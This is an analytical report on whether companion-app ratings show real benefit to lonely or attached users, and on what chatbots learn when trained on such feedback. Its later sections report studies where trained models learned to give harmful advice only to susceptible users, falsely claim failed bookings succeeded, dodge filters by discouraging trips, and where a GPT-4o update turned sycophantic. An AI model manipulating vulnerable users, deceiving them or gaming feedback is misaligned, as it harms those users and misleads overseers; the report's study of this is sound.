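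In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tried to find out whether loneliness comes before or after turning to AI for companionship. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. PsyPost gives the sample as 2,149, counting everyone who completed at least one survey. News reports often summarise the result as a vicious circle in which loneliness and chatbot use lead to each other.

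The published abstract is more cautious. When Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but they found no significant effect in the other direction. The evidence for the two directions therefore comes from different measures. A bad week can more easily distort the answer to a single question, although a very stable measure could also be slow to register a real change. Adevărul quotes Folk describing the effect of chatbot use on loneliness as small.

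### Why the results differ

Differences in when the studies measured loneliness explain some of their disagreement. Suppose a conversation lowers loneliness by 20 points for two hours. Averaged over sixteen waking hours, that is a reduction of 2.5 points, which a questionnaire about life in general could easily miss. The same conversation might also take up an evening the user would otherwise have spent keeping up a friendship. De Freitas and colleagues' fifteen-minute findings and Li's two-week findings could therefore both be correct.

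The comparison matters just as much. A companion looks better than doing nothing, about equal to a journal, and worse than another student. The right comparison for each user is with what she would have done without the app. If Ruth's friends have moved away, she would probably be doing nothing otherwise, so the week-long experiment is the best guide to what she gains. If she has been turning down invitations, she would otherwise be with friends, so Li's study is the better guide.

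*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* concludes that support from an AI has an advantage only for people who wanted it from an AI. Most trials assign the conversations, so they may underestimate how much companion users benefit from an app they picked themselves, and the French result is the most open to this objection.

Because people choose whether to use a companion app, surveys can make a helpful app look harmful. Suppose people who install one start with an average loneliness of 60 out of 100, while everyone else averages 40, and the app lowers each user's score by 5. Users will still be 15 points lonelier than non-users. A survey of six European countries, described by PsyPost, found more psychological distress among users of social chatbots in every country. We would expect this if the apps cause distress, but also if distressed people seek them out. People's choices can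 also make an app look more helpful than it is, since someone who installs it in the worst week of her year will probably feel better a month later whatever the app does.

An average near zero might also combine a modest gain for many with a serious loss for a few, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues' "fulfilled" users scored high on problematic use but were less lonely than average, so even heavy, hard-to-control use doesn't always go with a poor social life.

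### The direction and size of the rating error

There is little sign that users misreport how much a companion comforts them in the moment. People say they feel less lonely after a conversation with one, and nobody is better placed to judge how lonely they feel right then. A five-star rating is probably accurate if it means "this helped tonight".

Satisfaction signals probably overstate lasting benefit on average. Students felt as close to a chatbot as others did to a person, and French adults found their AI conversations pleasant, but neither group became less lonely. Among the randomised trials in this report that lasted at least two weeks and included people with no assigned chatbot, none found that the chatbot reduced loneliness. The five-month Replika study is the main contrary evidence and is worth replicating.

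The error seems to come mostly from users giving high ratings to apps that have almost no benefit, rather than to apps that do great harm. Precisely measured causal effects are around a tenth of a standard deviation or less. The much larger gap among Character.AI's companionship users may mainly reflect who comes to the app. The second premise is probably true of lasting loneliness, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that companion apps make the typical user much worse off.

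For strongly attached users, the size of the error is unknown. No study here recorded their satisfaction and then measured the app's effect on them over several months against a fair comparison group. Researchers could adapt Zhao and colleagues' method by asking long-term Replika users to rate the app, paying a random half to stop using it for a month, and checking whether those who gave it five stars lost more by stopping than those who gave it three. They would need to recruit very carefully, because some users may be relying on the app to stay alive.

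## Whether the most affected users can judge the harm

If Ruth's companion app is making her worse off and she realises it, she can lower her rating, complain or leave. According to the third premise, the most affected users are the least able to notice that anything is wrong, so this correction fails for them. The premise could mean at least four things, only some of which would make her ratings wrong.

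Ruth might not notice the harm, or she might notice it and carry on, as many smokers do. The relationship might have changed the standards she judges the app by, so that dinner with friends now seems tiring compared with an evening with a companion who never interrupts. Or she might see her present life clearly but not know what it would have been like without the app.

| If a user whom the app harms... | Star ratings | Return visits and payments |
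|---|---|---|
| does not notice the harm | Too high | Too high |
| notices but continues | May be accurate | Too high |
| judges by changed standards | Too high by her old standards, perhaps accurate by her new ones | Same as for ratings |
| cannot see the life she would otherwise have had | Probably too high | Probably too high |

A user who notices the harm but keeps using the app may give it two stars, so the company can learn about the harm from its ratings. If the company judges satisfaction by daily sessions instead, it will wrongly conclude that she is happy with the app.

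Users can't observe how their lives would have gone without the app. This limits casual users too, and it can also make people underrate an app that has helped them. It supports the claim that the most affected users are worse judges of harm only if attachment makes the comparison harder. It probably does for someone who has talked to a companion every night for three years and barely remembers her evenings before that.

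### Harm that users do not notice

The best evidence on whether ratings fall when users are harmed comes from ratings of Claude, a general assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper.

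The researchers used Claude models to classify each conversation by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Claude might distort a user's beliefs by confirming his suspicion that the government is watching him. It might distort a user's values if she regularly asks it to judge whether she is a good person. It might distort a user's actions by writing messages to his girlfriend that he sends unchanged. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

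Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But they rated conversations well below average when they had acted or made judgements against their own values.

A separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, from one week in December 2025, helps explain the difference. Some users had ended relationships or moved house because of false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still held those beliefs. Users who had sent messages drafted by Claude sometimes returned and said things like "it wasn't me". At face value, then, harm lowers ratings only when people recognise it.

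However, that contrast comes partly from how the researchers categorized the conversations. They often used a user's regret as evidence that the user had acted against their own values, and someone who regrets a conversation is unlikely to rate it highly. Their examples of users who had adopted false beliefs include people who wrote "you've opened my eyes" or thanked Claude, which few people would do before giving a thumbs-down.

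Ratings of conversations with only the potential for distortion depend less on how users reacted, but timing may have inflated them. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and conversations with this potential also became more common. They therefore come disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings overall. The highest monthly share was 83.7%, so timing could account for up to about four percentage points of any lead over the average. Sharma and colleagues say the pattern held across subject areas, but they don't mention checking it month by month.

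The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked a harmful conversation for reasons unrelated to the harm. We don't know how the same users would have rated a conversation in which Claude disagreed with them.

A bigger limitation for companion apps is that Sharma and colleagues compared ratings by type of distortion, not by users' attachment or reliance. Among conversations with potential for distortion, they found signs of actual harm more often when the user seemed more attached to Claude. But the study doesn't show whether attached users rate harmful conversations more generously than other people do. Ruth's situation may also differ, because her chatbot might never have told her anything false. The study is decent evidence that a thumbs-up is a poor test of whether a chatbot has misled someone, but weaker evidence about slow changes in a person's social life.

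Research on drug addiction suggests that people with a disorder can be less able to recognise it, which psychologists call "impaired insight". In the US government's annual survey of drug use, more than nine in ten people who have a substance use disorder and get no treatment say they don't need any. Some of them are probably right, because the definition of the disorder includes mild cases.

Moeller, Maloney and colleagues (2010), in *Impaired insight in cocaine addiction*, tested insight in the laboratory. They asked 42 people with cocaine addiction and 23 healthy volunteers to choose repeatedly between four kinds of picture, one related to cocaine, and then to say which kind they had chosen most often. Those who tested positive for recent cocaine use answered less accurately than the healthy volunteers, and they had also chosen the most cocaine pictures.

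This is only weak support for the premise about companion apps. Cocaine acts directly on the brain, the study was small, and forgetting which pictures one chose is very different from failing to notice that one's friendships have lapsed. But a companion company could cheaply run a similar test by asking users how many hours they spent on the app that week and comparing their answers with its logs. If attached users underestimated their hours by more than equally heavy users who weren't attached, the premise would have considerably stronger support.

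### Users who notice and carry on

Many people know that a chatbot is harming them. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), Shen, Huang and colleagues searched 14 Reddit forums and found 334 posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. The main attraction was role-play in 125 of these, emotional attachment to the chatbot in 86, and an endless search for information in only 13.

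Of the 334 entries, 197 described symptoms. In 55% of those, the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts. In 32% it interfered with other parts of life, and in 23% the person had tried to cut down and failed.

Some of these people understood their situation very well. One described the hardest part as "knowing it isn't real, but being too used to it to stop". Another kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and felt physical pain in the chest when doing anything else. A third objected to the message that Character.AI shows to people who try to delete their accounts, which mentions "the love that we shared", and called it manipulative. (The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect people's privacy.)

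UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the university's own account of the study, acknowledges that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis. These users have noticed a problem, though they may be wrong to call it addiction.

Shen and colleagues included only people who reported a problem themselves, so the study leaves out anyone who was badly affected but thought everything was fine. The posts show that some affected users notice the harm, but they can't show what share do.

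*Too human and not human enough*, an earlier study by Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), is slightly better on this point because the researchers looked for posts about mental health, not for people who called themselves addicted. According to Scientific American, they read nearly 600 Reddit posts from between 2017 and 2021 to examine how Replika users described the app's effects on them. Many users praised it for supporting them through existing mental health conditions and making them feel less alone. Others described harm, including a case in which the chatbot told a user to self-harm.

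Laestadius and colleagues found that emotional dependence on Replika resembled dependence on a person in that users felt the chatbot had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after. Someone who feels this may keep using the app out of duty even after deciding that it is bad for her, much as people stay in unhappy relationships to avoid hurting their partner.

*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes Replika and ChatGPT users who formed deep attachments to their chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Such users are not simply deluded, but people can understand exactly what a chatbot is and still be wrong about how it affects their lives.

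How the users on Reddit would appear in a company's data depends on the measure. For example, someone who deletes a companion app on day 10, reinstalls it on day 28 and is using it on day 30 counts as retained. Of the 28 people in Shen and colleagues' data who reported on trying to break the habit, 15 said their attempts hadn't helped. Sharma and colleagues also describe heavily reliant users who kept going back to Claude after saying they meant to manage on their own. Return visits are therefore poor evidence that a user approves of the app on reflection.

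Their star ratings might be more accurate, but nobody has linked such posts to the ratings the same people gave. A user who resents an app's hold on him might give it one star. He might also give every reply four stars out of four, because the replies are so good that he can't stop using the app.

The third premise is too strong, because some heavily affected users can describe the harm better than any researcher could. A more defensible version is that some users don't notice the harm, and many who do keep using the app. That is enough to make return visits a misleading measure of satisfaction, but it doesn't show how often star ratings are wrong.

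### Standards that the relationship has changed

People can become satisfied by lowering their expectations. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that changes to fit what is available without the person choosing to change it. The fox is sincere when he says he doesn't want the grapes, but his contentment is poor evidence that he is as well off as he would be if he could reach them.

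In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable source of clean water. They apparently didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy until a government programme gave them something to compare their lives with, and then they became much less content. Satisfaction surveys would have found few complaints before the programme and more afterwards, which would have suggested that the programme had made things worse.

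Elster's idea applies most easily to a user who has no one to talk to and has stopped wanting company. Ruth's case is different because her friends still invite her out. If her standards have changed, it is because the app makes friends look worse by comparison. AI companions answer immediately at any hour, rarely disagree and never need a favour. Several of the posts that Laestadius and colleagues read described Replika as better than friends because it listened and didn't judge.

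Those users might simply have had bad friends. Still, one result fits the idea that users' standards can shift. Liu and colleagues' "fulfilled" group said the chatbot had made talking to people easier and more enjoyable, but also that they had become less interested in doing so. People normally want more of something when it becomes easier and more pleasant. These were self-reports from a single survey, though, so they can't show that the chatbot changed anyone's standards.

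Changed standards don't automatically make a rating wrong. Parents often care much less about parties than they did before they had children, and nobody concludes that they are mistaken about being happy. Ruth might likewise say she has discovered that she prefers quiet evenings. To dismiss this, we would need a reason to trust her old preferences over her new ones.

One possible reason is how her standards changed. If she thought about her friendships and decided to have fewer of them, her new standards seem as much hers as the old ones. They would seem less her own if her companion had told her night after night that nobody else understood her. Another approach is to give her recent experience of both kinds of life and then ask again. Her new answer could still be wrong, but she would be comparing the app with something she remembered.

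### The life the user would otherwise have had

The economists Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow ran a test of this kind on Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They first asked American users how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. Economists usually treat such a figure as a measure of how much a product benefits its users, and it is a far more demanding satisfaction signal than a star rating.

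The researchers then randomly chose some of the people who would accept less than $102 and paid them that amount to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day for the average person, who spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the group that kept Facebook.

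After four weeks without Facebook, people wanted less money to give it up for another four weeks than people who had kept using it. They also used it about a fifth less in the following weeks, although they were free to return. The amount they originally wanted had apparently overstated what Facebook was worth to them, and they could see this only after living without it. However, the break also left them less informed about the news.

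The experiment is valuable for the argument about companion apps because it doesn't depend on users' current opinions. It compares people who stopped with similar people who didn't, so it would detect unnoticed harms and benefits equally well. If Ruth stopped using her companion for a month and became lonelier than a comparable user who had kept hers, Ruth's five-star rating would look much more credible.

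A user's judgment after a break isn't neutral either. People may miss a good friend less after a month apart than they did in the first week, even if the friendship was valuable. Users who value a companion app less after a break may have realized it was worth less than they thought, or the bond may have faded. It therefore helps that Allcott and colleagues also measured well-being, though mostly by asking people how they felt.

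Allcott and colleagues also left out anyone who wanted more than $102 to stop. On a companion app, that limit would probably exclude many of the most attached users. Zhao and colleagues' similar experiment with AI assistants had the same weakness. Even a very well-run test of this kind would therefore mainly measure the effects on moderately attached users, unless the researchers could offer much larger payments and make sure participants were safe without the app.

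### Whether satisfaction counts as a symptom

A defender of companion apps might object that, under this argument, nothing Ruth says could count in the app's favour. If she says that the app harms her, her report is accepted, but if she says that it helps, she must be too dependent to see the harm.

The complaint is justified against anyone who cites her five-star rating as evidence of harm. A five-star rating is evidence of harm only if users the app hasn't helped are more likely to give one than users it has helped. Suppose that 70% of an app's users are better off because of it, and that 80% of those users and 70% of the rest give it five stars. A five-star rating then raises the chance that a user is better off from 70% to 73%, so it is weak evidence of benefit.

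A five-star rating would be evidence of harm only if more than 80% of the remaining users gave five stars. At 90%, the chance that a user who gave five stars is better off would fall to 67%. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that something like this may happen when a chatbot endorses false beliefs, but nobody has shown that it happens with attachment.

The claim that the most affected users cannot judge the harm is falsifiable if its supporters say in advance what evidence would change their minds. They could predict that the most attached users will underestimate their hours of use the most, or that long-term users who give up an app for a month will be less lonely than those who keep it. If both predictions failed, supporters should accept that the users' ratings were more accurate than they had thought. If they still called those users dependent, the claim would be unfalsifiable,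 as its critics say.

### Whether researchers have shown attachment or addiction

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review that casts doubt on the terms used in this debate. In the review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors examined 12 original studies of people's involvement with robots and chatbots to see what each had actually measured.

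They counted a bond as attachment only if it showed all four of the classic signs, from seeking closeness to distress at separation. For addiction, they looked for signs such as losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite harm. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies hadn't established either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

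Other researchers are less strict. *Human-AI attachment* maintains that some apps, including Replika, evoke attachment behaviours like those in human relationships. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* argues that users' grief, anger and distress when Replika removed its erotic role-play resembled withdrawal, even if nobody could diagnose it clinically. But people would also be upset if a company took away something that was good for them, so the reaction is consistent with either view.

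*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that researchers measure "AI dependence" either by adapting scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction or by developing their own. Some of these new scales may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. A programmer who feels lost when Claude is down might score highly on such a scale without being emotionally attached to Claude.

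The reviewers had lost the records of their original search and describe their set of studies as incomplete. The review covers work up to 2025, so it omits Shen and colleagues' study, which reports many of the signs the reviewers were looking for. But that study relies on self-selected Reddit posts, which would not satisfy a strict reviewer, and Impram and colleagues are right that studies often use clinical terms too loosely.

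If companion use is not an addiction, laboratory findings about cocaine users are weak evidence about whether Ruth has noticed what is happening to her. The rest of the third premise is unaffected, because it doesn't require a diagnosis. People well short of any clinical threshold can keep using an app against their better judgement, just as many people watch more television than they think is good for them. They can also misjudge what their lives would have been like without the app.

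### Isolated and disabled users

The most serious objection to distrusting attached users' reports of satisfaction is that the users whose reports look most suspicious are often lonely, ill or disabled, and other people already discount what they say about their own lives. For some of them, a companion app may be the best option available. If researchers treat their praise as a sign of dependence, the people with the most to lose have no way to defend the app.

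When disabled people say that their lives are going well, others often explain this away as an adaptive preference. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes argues that this explanation works only for someone who already believes that being disabled makes life worse, so it can't serve as evidence for that belief. Similarly, nobody can show that a companion app is harmful by arguing that its users' standards have changed, because they would need to know that the app is harmful before they had a reason to explain away the users' satisfaction.

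One reply is that the argument is about what a company may conclude from its data, not who should be allowed to use the product. A company can doubt that high ratings prove benefit and still let everyone keep using the chatbot. This is correct but incomplete, because the company might also change the product. If it made the chatbot colder out of concern for users like Ruth, a housebound user would also lose the warmth that comforted him, and he would have good reason to ask why nobody had believed that it helped him.

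A better reply is to ask these users for more information instead of trusting them less. A five-star rating reveals very little about the user who gave it. The Elon respondent isolated by illness revealed far more in a sentence or two about relying on AI for their social needs. A company that asked users what they would be doing without the app would learn something that ratings can't show, without assuming that anyone was confused.

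### A housebound user and a user who has withdrawn from friends

Suppose Daniel has a lung disease that has kept him indoors for two years. He installed a companion app a year ago, talks to it for two hours every evening and gives it five stars. Ruth has used the app for just as long and as often and gives it the same rating, but friends still invite her out and she usually says no. Both feel wretched when the app goes down for a night.

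If we could score their lives out of 100, Daniel might score 45 with the app and 35 without it, while Ruth might score 60 with it and 70 without it. In this example, the app helps him and harms her by 10 points each. But Ruth would still score higher than Daniel on a well-being questionnaire, so a company that used one to look for harmed users would worry about Daniel instead of Ruth.

Hours of use wouldn't distinguish Daniel from Ruth either. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, similar amounts of use among older people can accompany casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance or a much more central role in managing emotions. Even knowing that the app plays a central emotional role wouldn't distinguish Daniel from Ruth, since both rely on it.

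Their conversations might contain better clues. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. They looked separately for signs of overreliance on the chatbot and signs of harm to the user or their relationships. They found signs of overreliance in 72 conversations (63.2%) and signs of harm in 12 (10.5%).

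Heavy reliance is therefore a poor substitute for evidence of harm. But a transcript includes only what the user mentions. If Ruth tells her companion that she has cancelled dinner again, a careful reader has a useful clue. She might equally decline the invitation by text and never mention it to the companion.

The order of events would be more informative. Daniel's contact with other people fell when he became ill, a year before he installed the app, so the app can't have caused the original loss. If Ruth saw her friends most weeks until she installed it and then began to refuse invitations, displacement becomes more likely but not certain, because depression could have led her both to install the app and to stop going out. Asking about invitations would also distinguish this case from the one in which her friends have moved away, because she would then have few invitations to refuse.

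Taking the app away for a month would be the most direct test, but it could be cruel to Daniel and perhaps dangerous. A gentler test would be to let both of them keep the app and offer them more human company. A charity could arrange for someone to visit Daniel every week, and a friend could offer to come to Ruth's flat so she wouldn't have to go out. If Daniel welcomed the visits and used the app less on those evenings, it would look as though the app had been making up for a lack of company. If Ruth kept refusing because she would rather talk to her companion, it would be reasonable to worry that the app was displacing her friends.

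The offer wouldn't settle everything. Daniel might refuse a visitor because strangers exhaust him, or because after two years indoors he has persuaded himself that he doesn't want company, as Elster's fox might. Ruth might refuse because she has never much liked that friend. Their reasons would matter, and they are the best people to ask about them.

Many users will fall somewhere between the two. Among Claude conversations with marked signs of reliance, Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter involved people with no working human support, because it was absent, estranged or rejected. Most involved people with some support and some gaps. Someone in Daniel's position might benefit greatly from his companion but also have stopped phoning his brother since installing it. His five-star rating could then accurately reflect the companion's value on evenings he would have spent alone,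 but not the loss of those phone calls.

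## What models learn when trained on attached users' feedback

If Ruth's five-star ratings are misleading, a company that trains its chatbot on them may change how the chatbot talks to her. That change could make her more attached, and her next ratings would go into the next round of training.

### How a feedback loop could form

Suppose Ruth tells her companion that she might go to a friend's birthday dinner. One possible reply is "Have a lovely time!" and another is "I'll miss you tonight." Training on approval could make the wistful reply a habit in four steps:

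1. Ruth responds better to the reply that deepens the bond, by giving it a thumbs-up or staying to chat.
2. The company trains on that signal, and the chatbot produces more replies like it.
3. Those replies make Ruth more attached.
4. Ruth now talks more and rewards such replies more strongly, so the next round of data favours them even more.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes attachment as a predictable consequence of optimising a system for warmth and continued engagement. The paper argues for this link without measuring it, and the evidence for the four steps is uneven.

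The evidence that bonding replies get better signals is mostly correlational. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which chatbots seemed to feed users' false beliefs, including some with users who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, even allowing for how far into the conversation the message came. Chai's old labelling rule rewarded replies that users kept responding to, so it would tend to count romantic replies as good ones. But someone falling in love with a chatbot will probably both write romantic messages and talk for hours, so the messages may not have caused the extra length.

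Training on approval clearly changes a chatbot's replies, but the chatbot can also pick up habits that earn no direct reward. Nie and colleagues at Meta removed every emoji from the text that their reward model scored, so that emojis could not earn reward directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was imitating earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. Endearments from attached users' conversations might spread in the same way, even if the reward model didn't score them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

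The best evidence that replies change users is the randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which relationship-seeking AI produced more separation distress than relationship-avoiding AI. Users' own accounts are consistent with this result. One person in the Reddit posts that Shen and colleagues collected had enjoyed "getting complimented endlessly", and the researchers interpret this kind of constant validation as deepening dependence.

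The last step is mostly inference. Meta rebuilds part of its training data from recent conversations each time it updates the model. It has good reason to do this, because in one test, training on conversations with the latest version raised the depth of engagement by 10.6% compared with training on conversations with older versions. A company that retrains this way keeps learning from users after any effect its previous chatbot had on them. However, Nie and colleagues don't report whether those users had become more attached, and no study here follows the same people through several rounds of retraining.

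The feedback loop could also slow down by itself. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues preferred moderate warmth to full strength, so training on their ratings would probably have made a cold chatbot warmer only until it reached a moderate level.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the main experiment on what a model learns when some of its raters are susceptible to bad replies, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in four settings, including a therapy chatbot.

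For the therapy setting, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent thousands of people with problems such as gambling, drinking or social isolation, each with a short profile and a message for the chatbot. After the chatbot replied, another copy of Llama took the user's point of view and scored the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, collected new conversations with it, and repeated the process until scores stopped rising.

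At first, every simulated user gave high scores to replies that supported the harmful thing they wanted to do. The original model had behaved well in this setting, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

The researchers then gave most users profiles implying that they were independent and could make their own decisions. The remaining users' profiles implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this susceptible group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to respond appropriately to nearly everyone else.

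One comparison, from a version with 10% susceptible users, involves a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who is struggling to stay awake at work. When his profile said he was overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take a "small hit". When the researchers changed only his character traits, making him open to other ways of managing stress, the model praised him for staying clean and challenged his belief that he needed the drug for his job.

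The model could identify susceptible users without being told who they were. In another version, susceptible users had red things in their profiles, such as a lucky red armband, and the others had blue things. The model learned to treat people according to colour. When the opening messages didn't distinguish the two groups, the model had to tell them apart through conversation and made more mistakes, giving harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the rest.

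The experiment doesn't show that training on Ruth's ratings would have the same effect, even though "overdependent on the chatbot" is close to a description of emotional dependence. The researchers had instructed the susceptible users to reward bad replies, so the result shows what a model can learn if some users do this, not that attached users do. The model also learned to encourage things like drug use, not to deepen a bond. Each therapy conversation contained only one reply from the chatbot, so no simulated user could become more attached over time.

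A different setting comes closer to testing whether a model will change users to earn better ratings. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic, but it may be less so for companion apps, because skipping a dinner to spend the evening with a chatbot can be very pleasant at the time.

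The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They didn't test real users, which would have been expensive and, in a therapy setting, hard to justify ethically. They point to a same-year study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval taught models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, but not its application to attachment.

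The later studies considered here test chatbots' existing replies or a reward model's preferences. None repeats the experiment by training a companion on ratings from real attached users.

### Why averages hide the problem

A hypothetical example shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users are susceptible and want support for a harmful plan, while everyone else wants honest advice. All users rate replies either +1 or −1.

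| Whose harmful plans the chatbot supports | Rating from 980 other users | Rating from 20 susceptible users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | +1 | −1 | 0.96 |
| Everybody's | −1 | +1 | −0.96 |
| Only susceptible users' | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |

A chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would do best by giving everyone honest advice, but if it can tell them apart, training favours treating them differently. This raises the average by only 0.04, so a product manager would see a slightly better chatbot and have no particular reason to investigate.

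Spot checks could easily miss it too. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who reads 100 random conversations would see two of them on average and have a 13% chance of seeing none. Standard tests are worse, because their prompts may contain nothing that identifies a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues found that their therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

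The way a company selects its data can also magnify a small group's influence. Williams and colleagues used only the top 6.25% of conversations as positive examples. If every conversation with a susceptible user had made that cut, the 2% of users who were susceptible would have supplied about a third of the positive examples. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may have a similar bias, since people with strong feelings are probably more likely to rate a reply.

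### Whether safety training and filtering helped

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour by adding examples from two public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. The harmful behaviour fell only slightly, but the chatbot's scores on the public tests improved, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was fixed.

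The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to find and remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, GPT-4o-mini was good at spotting harmful conversations, and the ones it let through were much milder, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful replies from the borderline cases that remained.

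When the chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking system failed, the model trained without a filter learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the model instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

A filter on a companion app might likewise remove replies that beg the user to stay but leave the subtler hint that worked best in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

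### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

One real example involves a general assistant rather than a companion. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

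The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

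Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy to check their impression against. It trusted the users' positive signals and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

This is good evidence that training partly on approval can make a real product worse while its satisfaction data improve. It's weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings specifically, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test that separated their effects. It also doesn't show that attached users caused the shift, since almost anyone might give a thumbs-up to a compliment.

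The episode is also some evidence that user feedback can correct such errors. OpenAI says user feedback was among the signals it monitored in the two days after the release. But the change was sudden, and hundreds of millions of people could compare the new chatbot with the previous week's. It would be harder to notice a companion becoming slightly more possessive with each update.

### Anthropic's test of a reward model

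Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favours harmful replies, as we might expect of every reward model if user approval favours them. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, one that might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The user might ask the chatbot to confirm a claim or make a personal decision for them. They kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce such replies.

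They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples, the same best-of-N selection that Chai used. If the reward model gave disempowering replies higher scores, they should have become more common among those selected as the samples grew.

Using Anthropic's reward model didn't make replies with disempowering potential much more or less common. This is evidence against the simple worry that any model that learns from human approval will push chatbots towards replies that are bad for users. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and Sharma and colleagues explain that developers now often also train on synthetic data generated from written principles. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured conversations with disempowering potential,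 are therefore a poor guide to what a carefully built reward model will prefer.

The result isn't very reassuring, though, because the reward model didn't discourage disempowering replies either. Some of those replies may have been harmless, since they were classified by another model, which sometimes labeled replies differently when there was no apparent difference between them. Such random errors would also tend to hide a real preference. And the prompts were about judgement and advice, so a reward model could pass this test and still score replies like "I'll miss you tonight" higher.

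Applying the result to companion apps requires even more caution, because it concerns one company's reward model for a general assistant. Chai's past reward models learned from users' behaviour, with no written principles to counteract it.

### Changing what the model learns from

One possible correction is to ask for ratings later. A month after the birthday dinner, Ruth would know better whether she was glad to have stayed in. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, later ratings would also have given the warm chatbot a smaller lead. OpenAI promised in April 2025 to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but didn't say how it would measure this.

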